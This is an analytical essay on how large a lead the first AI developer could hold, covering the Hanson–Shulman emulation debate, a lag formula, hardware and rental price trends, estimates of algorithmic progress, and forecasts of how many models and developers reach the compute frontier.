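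Miller accepted that firm A, which has the efficient design, would get more from a dollar than firm B, which lacks it. But if investors expected B to be profitable in the long run, B could raise all the money it wanted, so A would have no financial advantage. Shulman replied that lenders must first believe they will be repaid, and a government might seize the project. A firm going through an intelligence explosion could offer absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, no court could make it pay, so its creditors would have to rely on its honour.

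In Miller's example, B lacks time as well as money, so even perfect capital markets would not fully solve its problem. Borrowed money buys h in Shulman's equation, but it doesn't help a team that can't yet run emulated researchers at a useful cost and has to hire from a limited supply of human experts. Who is right therefore depends on how long the leader can keep its design secret.

In the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Shulman noted that companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and armies keep them for much longer. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it was better at keeping its secrets from Germany. An emulation project could choose loyal people to scan, test their copies and regularly restore the copies from saved versions. Hanson thought firms would instead choose people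 for their sanity and earning power, and that copies might quarrel as twins do. He added that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more to each other than humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that secrets never last.

That is surely true, but a leak also has to be fast compared with the leader's progress. In the middle row of the table, the leader's knowledge grows by a factor of about 1.6 during six months of secrecy, and by a factor of nearly 150 with ten times the hardware. So even if Hanson is right that the lead would last less than a year, he could be wrong that it would do little harm to the others.

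### Which technology would be ready last

The first team gets the most from its hardware if computers were good enough long before the emulation worked. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that computers would match the brain's power first and a good enough model of brain cells would come later, producing "a sharp transition" to a world full of emulations. In his later book, *The Age of Em*, he expected cheap emulations within perhaps a century. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he listed cheap computers, detailed scans and models of every kind of brain cell as the requirements, and thought none of them was good enough yet.

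Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that brain emulation was most likely to be held back by computing power and the money for large scanning facilities. More funding helps with both, since a project can buy more machines, but it does less to fill gaps in neuroscience. By their figures, a project that could spend $1 billion on computing power instead of $1 million would reach the required amount 11 or 19 years sooner, depending on which price trend continued.

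Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures with project budgets between $1 million and $1 billion. Hardware was ready last in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. When he used a different dataset of past computer performance, those figures changed to 32, 51 and 17 per cent. Sandberg warned that the results largely reflected his own guesses, and how much they changed with the data supports his warning.

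The simulation also counted how many emulations a million dollars could run at the moment of success. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, the number was one at most, and in the extreme case a billion-dollar project could run only one copy. When scanning or neuroscience was last, the number was often in the hundreds and sometimes in the billions.

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, Hanson's argument is stronger, because the first team would have one expensive emulation rather than a large research workforce. Sandberg thought emulations would begin to compete with human workers at around a million dollars each. Bringing the cost down to that from a billion dollars would take 11 to 19 years of hardware progress at the 2008 rates, though the easy software savings that Hanson expected could shorten the wait greatly. Rivals would have time to copy the method and raise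 money. If neuroscience is the last requirement, the leader in Shulman's argument may start with a vast workforce. That case also weakens Hanson's explanation of why many teams would enter, since spending a billion dollars gives a team a much less certain chance of success when the science is not yet understood.

### What happened instead

The leading AI developers trained models on data instead of scanning brains, as Hanson had expected. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a defence of his book, he argued that at past rates of progress ordinary AI would take centuries, while brain emulations were likely to be ready sooner. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. That would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or about $175 million to $700 million a year, so one of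 Hanson's billion-dollar groups could afford only a few copies, and perhaps just one.

Parts of the 2008 exchange describe today's AI industry quite well. Frontier developers commonly sell access to their models while keeping the parameters on machines they control, much as Shulman and Yudkowsky expected. Anthropic's borrowing to pay for computing supports Miller's view of capital markets, although it relied on guarantees from suppliers. The best open-weight models lag the frontier by four months, well within the year Hanson discussed.

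Many well-funded developers entered the race, as Hanson predicted, but the cost of entry at the frontier rose. He pictured a single price for the whole achievement, which would fall until dozens of groups could afford to gamble on it. An emulation that almost works may be worth very little, so its investors must spend nearly all the money before they know whether they have a product. A language model can attract customers while still well short of human ability, so a developer could enter cheaply, show results and raise money for a larger model.

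Many groups entered the field while training was cheap, and the cost of staying at the frontier then rose steeply. If that cost kept growing at the rate Cottier and colleagues found, a billion-dollar training run would become a trillion-dollar one in about eight years, or in five and a half at Epoch AI's faster rate. Dozens of groups could pay at the start but almost none could at the end, which is the reverse of Hanson's sequence.

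## How falling costs set the gap between first and later teams

A team that can't afford to cross a threshold today can expect to cross it later, as the price falls. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the wait.

### Three developers and one capability

In Pilz and colleagues' illustration, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual reach the same capability in turn. The company represents developers that can pay for sizeable training runs but don't try to lead. The illustration assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets better chips and algorithms at the same time, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves.

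A made-up example shows how the access and performance effects work together. Suppose the three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on a training run. Suppose also that a capability costs $4 billion at first and that its cost falls by three quarters each year.

| Year | Price of the capability | What a $1 billion model would have cost in year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 billion | $1 billion |
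| 1 | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 2 | $250 million | $16 billion |
| 3 | $63 million | $64 billion |
| 6 | $1 million | $4 trillion |

The middle column shows the access effect, which is the fall in the investment i needed for a fixed performance p in the formula p = f_a(f_h(i)). The right-hand column shows the performance effect, where p improves while i stays fixed. The large investor reaches the capability after one year, the mid-sized company after two years and eight months, and the individual after six years. By then the large investor can train a model that would have cost $4 trillion at the start.

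A small improvement in a model's performance sometimes brings a large improvement in what it can do, as when language models became able to add three-digit numbers. When falling costs first make such an ability possible, Pilz and colleagues expect only large investors to have it for a while, and perhaps only one of them. This applies only to abilities that need a lot of computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Many developers could therefore have afforded a similar run from the start.

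The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and further spending on that task brings almost no improvement. The access effect continues, so smaller developers gradually catch up. A ceiling can also be practical. A device that obeys a fixed list of spoken commands doesn't become more useful when it learns to recognise rarer words. The work of an AI researcher has no obvious ceiling of either kind.

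Even a short lag may matter a great deal in some cases. In some markets a leader can stay dominant after others have matched its technology. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it inconvenient for customers to switch. A leader can also use early profits to achieve economies of scale. In a zero-sum contest, where a competitor gains only by beating an opponent, a slight edge can bring most of the reward. For example, a trading firm whose program is slightly faster than its rivals' can take profits that they miss.

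### How long the follower waits

Pilz and colleagues don't calculate the length of the wait, but it follows from their assumptions if the price falls at a steady rate. Let C be the price of crossing the threshold today, and let it fall by a factor of g each year, so that after t years it is C/g^t. A leader with budget B crosses when the price equals B, after ln(C/B) ÷ ln g years. A follower with a budget R times smaller crosses when the price equals B/R, after ln(RC/B) ÷ ln g years. The difference is:

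lag = ln R ÷ ln g

If all budgets grow by a factor of s a year, teams can reach the threshold sooner, and g × s replaces g.

Chip performance per dollar has historically doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, quotes Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Multiplying the two factors gives a g of about 3.9. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, and if better chips account for a factor of 1.4, higher spending must account for the remaining factor of 3.57.

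| What brings the threshold closer | Lag with a tenth of the leader's budget | Lag with half the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 6.8 years | 2.1 years |
| Better chips and algorithms | 1.7 years | 0.5 years |
| Better chips and algorithms, and spending that grows 3.57-fold a year | 0.9 years | 0.26 years |

Two cases from AI suggest that the middle row is realistic. The cost of classifying images fell 200-fold between 2017 and 2021, or by a factor of 3.8 a year. If Mosaic really matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price after two years, that cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year.

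The price C cancels out of the formula, so the lag doesn't depend on how cheap hardware is. If all chips became ten times cheaper tomorrow and prices then fell at the old rate, every team that hadn't yet reached the threshold would reach it 1.7 years earlier (with g at 3.9), and the gaps between them would stay the same. Only a faster fall in prices or more equal budgets would shorten the lag.

The claim that many teams will cross the threshold once it is affordable is ambiguous, because what is affordable depends on a team's budget. The richest team always crosses when the price falls to its whole budget, while the others can't yet pay. For a team with a tenth of that budget, the threshold is still ten times too expensive.

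The exception is a sudden drop in cost. Suppose reaching a threshold costs $5 billion, the leader has $1 billion and a follower has $100 million. If both learn at the same time of a new algorithm that cuts the cost a hundredfold, to $50 million, both can afford to reach the threshold that day. This is the case where the idea arrives last, after the hardware.

Budget ratios also change. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment in computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the large investors. If the leader's budget grows 3.57-fold a year and the follower's stays fixed, the budget ratio R grows too. Each year that passes before the leader crosses its next threshold then adds about 11 months to the follower's lag at that threshold. A follower whose budget grows faster than the leader's can narrow the gap. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's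 spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, rates at which a twofold gap would close in about 2.4 years.

### Chips got cheaper to buy, then more expensive to rent

Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar grows 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent, is still the newest for hardware. Epoch AI used sales of 24 chips, dividing the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, after inflation.

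Performance per dollar improved unevenly. It grew by only 6 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. If it relied on hardware gains alone, a follower with half the leader's budget would wait 12 years to afford the computing power the leader used at the slower rate, and one year at the faster rate. A lag of a few months could depend largely on when the next generation of chips comes out.

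Some developers also get more computing per dollar than others. At the end of 2025, a dollar Google spent on its own TPU v6e chip bought about 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, so an outside customer would get less performance per dollar. A company with this advantage can buy 2.5 times as many operations as a rival with the same budget, a lead of about eight months when g is 3.9. R should therefore compare the operations each team can buy.

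Epoch AI's series covers purchases and stops at the end of 2025. Many teams rent, and rents have risen recently after a longer decline. IntuitionLabs quotes figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put short-term H100 contracts at $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.83 in February 2026. But one-year H100 contracts were already getting more expensive, rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These figures cover different kinds of contract, so they don't form a single series, but they give no sign that rents fell back.

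An H100 performs the same number of operations whatever it costs to rent, so the rise from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour cut the operations that a dollar buys by 28 per cent in five months. Renting newer chips would not obviously have avoided this loss. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares prices advertised in October 2024 and November 2026. The median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, and the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Only chips from before 2020 became cheaper. The mix of listings changes from month to month, so part of the rise for the newest group may come from more powerful chips joining it.

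SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand for AI agents and for generated images and video, and to the price of memory. AI chips need a lot of fast memory to hold a model's parameters. According to Epoch AI, memory now accounts for 63 per cent of the chips' component costs, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. When memory prices jumped in January 2026, server makers raised their prices by even more. Some data-centre operators then delayed or abandoned new projects, which left fewer chips to rent.

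Contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose by about 80 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 per cent in the third, according to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together, these increases make memory two and a half times as expensive within six months. The market researcher TrendForce expects smaller rises but no fall, with a further increase of 8 to 31 per cent over 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take up 68 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47 per cent in 2026.

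Rising hardware prices lengthen the lag because they make g smaller, whereas prices that are high but steady don't affect it. Suppose rents rise by 38 per cent a year while better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year. The price of a threshold then falls by a factor of about 2.2 a year, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget waits three years. If hardware improved by 49 per cent a year instead of rents rising, the wait would be half as long. If rents rose without any algorithmic gains, the follower couldn't reach the threshold until rents fell far enough or it found more money.

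The shortage has also hit small teams harder. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis looked for clusters of just 64 H100 or H200 chips and found that half the providers it asked had none available. The large AI developers sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips at a time. They were also renewing leases on older chips, which kept those chips off the market. Many smaller teams therefore had to pay the new prices or could not get chips at all, while the leaders kept using capacity they had booked earlier.

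### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms and training data have probably done more than better chips to lower the price of a given level of AI, but their effect is much harder to measure. Anson Ho, reviewing the evidence for Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls around tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. The margins of error in the published estimates he collected are wider, running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

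Researchers can measure the rate by choosing a level of ability and comparing how much computing successive models needed to reach it. Usually only a handful of models have published figures, so one unusual model can change the estimate enormously. Researchers can also fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, but they must then assume how computing, ability and time are related. In an earlier paper, Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which was clearly untrue. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as little as one-ninth of that paper's estimate.

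Individual comparisons still point to rapid progress. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Ho calculates a two- to fivefold improvement per year from a comparison of this kind.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three estimates of yearly progress nearly agree. Epoch AI's halving time of eight months means 2.8-fold, Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives threefold. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the threefold figure comes from the price of using models, which can fall without an equal fall in the cost of training them. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten a year. It reached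 threefold by looking only at open models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold annual gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate would make the later one about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't differ enough to make this plausible. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, which helps a follower only if it can get or make similar data. Another possible explanation is that some algorithms save more computing in larger training runs, and developers have made their runs larger.

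### Whether better algorithms favour the largest developers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, removing well-known improvements one at a time and measuring how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

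They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023, these results imply that models became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. Most of this gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been just 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than chips improved. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones.

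When progress depends on scale, the saving depends on the level of performance a team is aiming for. A follower aiming for the leader's threshold gets the saving that applies at that level, so scale-dependent progress doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag. The teams that gained little were training much weaker models. A high threshold may get cheaper faster than a low one.

The past rate may not continue, which is a more serious problem for followers. Every team already has the transformer, so adopting it can't lower the price of a future threshold again. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only part of their parameters for each word. Compared with an LSTM, these models seem to become 63 per cent more efficient every year because developers train larger ones. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are twice as efficient at every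 size, so the annual improvement is zero. If nobody found anything better, only hardware gains would help followers, and the lags would return to those in the top row of the first lag table.

Such a pessimistic forecast doesn't fit recent experience very well. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. The experiments are also limited, since the largest used about 10^18 FLOP and the results for 2023 depend on extending a trend across several orders of magnitude. The experiments leave out improvements in data and everything developers have invented since 2023, including the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) behind much recent progress.

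*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs and gives an extreme model of it:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is a team's training compute. Better algorithms help a team only while A is smaller than T. Suppose a threshold requires a capability of 100. When A is 5, a leader with 20 units of computing reaches it (5 × 20). Once A rises to 10, a follower with 10 units reaches it too (10 × 10). But a team with 5 units can't get beyond 25 (5 × 5), however good the algorithms become, and has to wait until it can afford twice as much computing. In this model, better algorithms quickly close the gap between the leader and its nearest rivals but don't help teams further back.

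The paper suggests a reason this pattern might not last. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected computing to keep growing. If computing became scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that work on a small scale.

Large developers may also discover important methods earlier. An algorithm whose advantage grows with scale shows little benefit in a small experiment, so a team with few chips might test it and reject it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier has come mainly from more computing, while technical improvements have mattered most below the frontier, where they make existing abilities cheaper. It also finds that developers keep a meaningful part of these improvements to themselves.

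### The lag at the latest rates

With hardware improving by 49 per cent a year, the lag depends mostly on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. The last two columns assume that both teams' spending grows 3.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the growth in frontier training costs.

| Algorithmic gain a year | Lag, a tenth of the budget | Lag, half the budget | A tenth, growing budgets | Half, growing budgets |
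|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 0.42 years |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.0 years | 0.61 years | 0.96 years | 0.29 years |
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 0.46 years | 0.84 years | 0.25 years |
| 10-fold (Ho, for Epoch AI) | 0.85 years | 0.26 years | 0.58 years | 0.18 years |

A team with a constant tenth of the leader's budget would be 2.1 years behind at the low end of Ho's range (twofold) and six months behind at the high end (50-fold). The lag grows with the logarithm of R, so a team with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits only twice as long as a team with a tenth. Growing budgets shorten the wait a great deal when algorithms improve slowly, but a follower benefits only if its budget grows as fast as the leader's.

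All these figures assume that followers learn of every improvement at once. In 2019 OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but in 2023 it revealed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues expect such secrets to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and staff changing employers. If followers get each algorithmic improvement d years late, and g_a is the annual gain from algorithms, the formula becomes:

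lag = (ln R + d × ln g_a) ÷ ln g

If algorithms improve threefold a year, hardware improves by 49 per cent a year and budgets stay constant, a follower that gets each algorithmic advance a year late falls about nine months further behind, whatever the budgets. The lag for a follower with half the leader's budget grows from under six months to over 14, and a follower with the same budget as the leader is about nine months behind.

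If the leader keeps some improvements secret permanently, the price falls more slowly for followers than for the leader. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models developers with small, fixed budgets, concludes that this would slow them considerably, but that they would still catch up in the long run as long as the field continued to share some improvements. If the leader's secrets get out after a year, keeping them until then helps it as much as tripling its budget would.

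## How many developers can pay for a frontier model

How long a follower waits depends on its budget relative to the leader's. The examples so far used made-up budgets, and few developers publish what they spend, but researchers can count the models trained with a given amount of computing and see who made them.

### Models above a fixed line

Governments also want this count because some regulate models by training compute. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Biden administration set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the next administration dropped in May 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will exceed such thresholds by the end of 2028.

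Kumar and Manning began by projecting the total amount of computing that AI would use, drawing on two growth rates. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that computing for all AI work would grow 3.4-fold a year. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher, for an average of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40 per cent of this computing would go on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. The rest would go on experiments and on running finished models.

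Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, each tenfold increase in model size had received about ten times as much computing in total. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest run therefore received about 90 per cent of the computing, and those in the next factor of ten about 9 per cent. They drew models at random from each size range until its computing was used up, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

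The table gives their median forecasts for the number of models released by the end of each year. The costs use the formula from Denain and Wu, assuming 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, so the true figures could easily be half or double these.

| Training compute | Cost of one run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 FLOP | $23 million | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
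| Over 10^26 FLOP | $225 million | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Over 10^27 FLOP | $2.3 billion | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| Over 10^28 FLOP | $23 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

When the forecast came out in April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Its 90 per cent intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

Every real count from 2020 to 2023 fell within Kumar and Manning's intervals, but this is a fairly weak test of their method because they had fitted it to data from the same years. The results also depend on some judgement calls. If the two growth rates get equal weight, the median for 10^25 FLOP rises from 165 to 195. If smaller models get a much larger share of the computing than in the past data, it rises to 359. That might be closer to the truth, because the database leaves out many smaller models that few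 people cite or use.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method, projecting the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models. It forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, with about 10 in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one.

### Why the group near the frontier stays small

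Kumar and Manning also estimated how many new models each year would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median estimate was between 14 and 16 in every year from 2025 to 2028. Over the same period, the estimated number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rose from 22 a year to 48.

A little algebra shows why the two counts behave so differently. Let T be all the training compute used in a year and S the share of it that goes to the largest run, which is then S × T in size. About 0.9 × T goes to models between a tenth of that size and the full size. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of this range is S × T ÷ √10. Dividing the computing by the typical size of a model gives the number of models:

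models within a factor of ten of the largest = 0.9 × T ÷ (S × T ÷ √10) ≈ 2.8 ÷ S

T cancels out, so adding to the world's total computing doesn't change the number of models near the frontier unless the largest run's share changes. The formula fits past years reasonably well. GPT-3 used about 46 per cent of the training compute in 2020, which implies six models near the frontier, and there were seven. Google's Minerva used 15 per cent in 2022, which implies 19, and there were 16.

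Each tenfold range of training compute contains about as many models as the range above it, because its models are a tenth the size and together use a tenth of the computing. A fixed compute threshold falls further below the frontier each year, so more of these ranges lie above it. If the largest training run grows 4.1-fold a year, the frontier rises by 0.61 orders of magnitude annually. With about 15 models in each order of magnitude, the number of new models above the threshold should increase by about nine each year. In the forecast for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it increases by eight to ten. The total number of models above the threshold therefore grows faster each year, though not exponentially.

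If a capability takes a fixed amount of computing to reach, many models will eventually reach it. When the first team does, however, only the small group near the frontier will be close behind. At the rates in the previous section, a team with a tenth of the leader's computing budget would need between ten months and a year and a half to catch up to that point. The forecast therefore supports the claim that many teams will eventually reach the same capability, but it gives no reason to expect more of them to arrive with the leader as computing gets cheaper.

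That group could grow if the largest training run took a smaller share of the year's training compute. This share is S, the "largest model share". If S is 50 per cent, at most two developers can train at that scale, compared with twenty if it is 5 per cent. Kumar and Manning let S vary between these values and treated low values as more likely, because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale, as xAI, Inflection and Mistral had recently begun to do. When they instead treated all values in the range as equally likely, the median for 10^25 FLOP fell from 165 to 137.

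The forecast therefore assumes competition at the frontier, and the past gives little guidance. The largest model share was 46 per cent in 2020 and 10 per cent in 2024. Epoch AI found that the number of notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run had grown by about 11 per cent a year since 2010, which would bring it to 11 in 2030. (It counts a base model and its later versions as one, which lowers its figures.) Because the trend is weak, its scenarios for 2030 range from three such models to 56. In the three-model scenario, only one or two developers keep paying for the largest clusters, which cost $30 billion each. The scenario with 56 models assumes that investors expect trillions of dollars in revenue from AI and that the largest cluster costs a trillion dollars.

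### From models to teams

A developer usually releases several large models, so there are fewer teams than models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers: seven American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of the models.

That is 2.75 models per developer. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the first models above 10^27 FLOP appear in 2026 and there are 27 by the end of 2028. At the same ratio, about ten developers would have built one by then, roughly two years after the first developer did. The forecast's 90 per cent interval is nine to 56 models, which would mean three to 20 developers. These developer counts are probably too high, because developers that have already built one such model will keep releasing more.

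Even fewer teams were near the frontier. The largest model on Epoch AI's list was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP. Only five developers (xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) had a model with estimated training compute of at least a tenth of that, and Meta's was still in training. Several models on the list had no estimate, but they all came from OpenAI and Google, so including them would not add another developer.

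A run at the lower line, 10^25 FLOP, costs about $23 million. That is less than the cost of many office buildings, yet only 12 developers had done one. But the final run is a small part of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu found this pattern at OpenAI, and found new evidence of it in the accounts that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed their shares. A newcomer also has to hire people who know how to use the chips, and needs some reason to think that customers will want another model.

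More recent counts don't show a growing number of developers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released 95 notable models of all sizes in 2025, compared with 98 in 2024 and 119 in 2023. American organisations made 50 of the 2025 models, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones five. OpenAI made 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven, together just over half of the total. The decline may shrink, because Epoch AI often adds models to its database late. But of the three newcomers that Kumar and Manning mentioned, only xAI is among the twenty organisations that Stanford HAI lists for 2025.

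Nobody outside the companies can properly check the forecast for 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their leading models or training datasets, and Epoch AI's table of models released up to June 2026 gives no training compute for most closed models. Some signs suggest that the count has grown more slowly than Kumar and Manning expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people, which strengthened doubts about making training runs ever larger. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5, released six months later, took 6.6×10^25 FLOP, hardly more than GPT-4.5.

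The supply of computing has also grown more slowly than 4.1-fold a year. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest runs grew at that rate, each year would bring about six more new models above a fixed line than the year before, instead of nine. At the lower line, however, the forecast seems accurate so far. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for all of 2026 was 32.

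More developers appear to be at the frontier when they are counted by their models' ability than by their computing. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, on which GPT-5 got 150 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By mid-June 2026, about ten months later, at least seven developers had a model that scored as high: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. DeepSeek was only 0.3 points short, well within the margin of error. But according to Epoch AI, six models in a row set a new record between November 2025 and June 2026, and all of them came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

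### Who holds the money and the chips

By the same formula as in the table, the training run for Grok 4 cost about $1.1 billion, with a plausible range of $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion. A run of 1.3×10^27 FLOP, the size suggested earlier for the largest models of 2026, would cost about $3 billion. If final runs took a tenth of research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a developer would need a research computing budget of about $30 billion. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and about half of its computing went on research and training in 2025. A $30 billion research budget is therefore possible for OpenAI, but probably for few other developers.

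Buying the machines costs much more than using them for one training run. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost roughly $35 billion. Epoch's median forecast is that the cluster for the largest training run will cost $200 billion by 2030.

Only a handful of companies spend on this scale. Epoch AI projected in June that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, which had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, would reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, even as computing became cheaper.

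The companies that own the chips are often not the ones training models on them. Google rents out a large part of its computing or uses it for other products, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing the five best-equipped American developers had at the end of 2025 for all their work, including serving customers. It expresses each developer's computing as the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

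| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The largest developer has less than three times as much computing as the fifth-largest. If their training budgets differ by the same factor, the lag formula implies that the fifth-largest is four to eight months behind the largest, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and everyone learns of the improvements at once. That gap is small enough for a real race, but only among about five American developers.

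All five had enough chips for a run like Grok 4's. At 25 per cent utilisation, such a run would take about 230,000 H100s for 100 days, well under half of what even SpaceXAI had. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the time, some 10 million of them outside these five developers. In principle, those 10 million could have let about 40 teams train models at the 2025 frontier at once, but most of the world's computing power was being used for other work.

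Chip supply has limits that money can't quickly remove. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese developers gain nothing directly from lower prices on chips they can't legally buy. China's own chips don't yet make up the difference. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia built on Huawei's Ascend chips has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

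### Whether a shortage of chips keeps newcomers out

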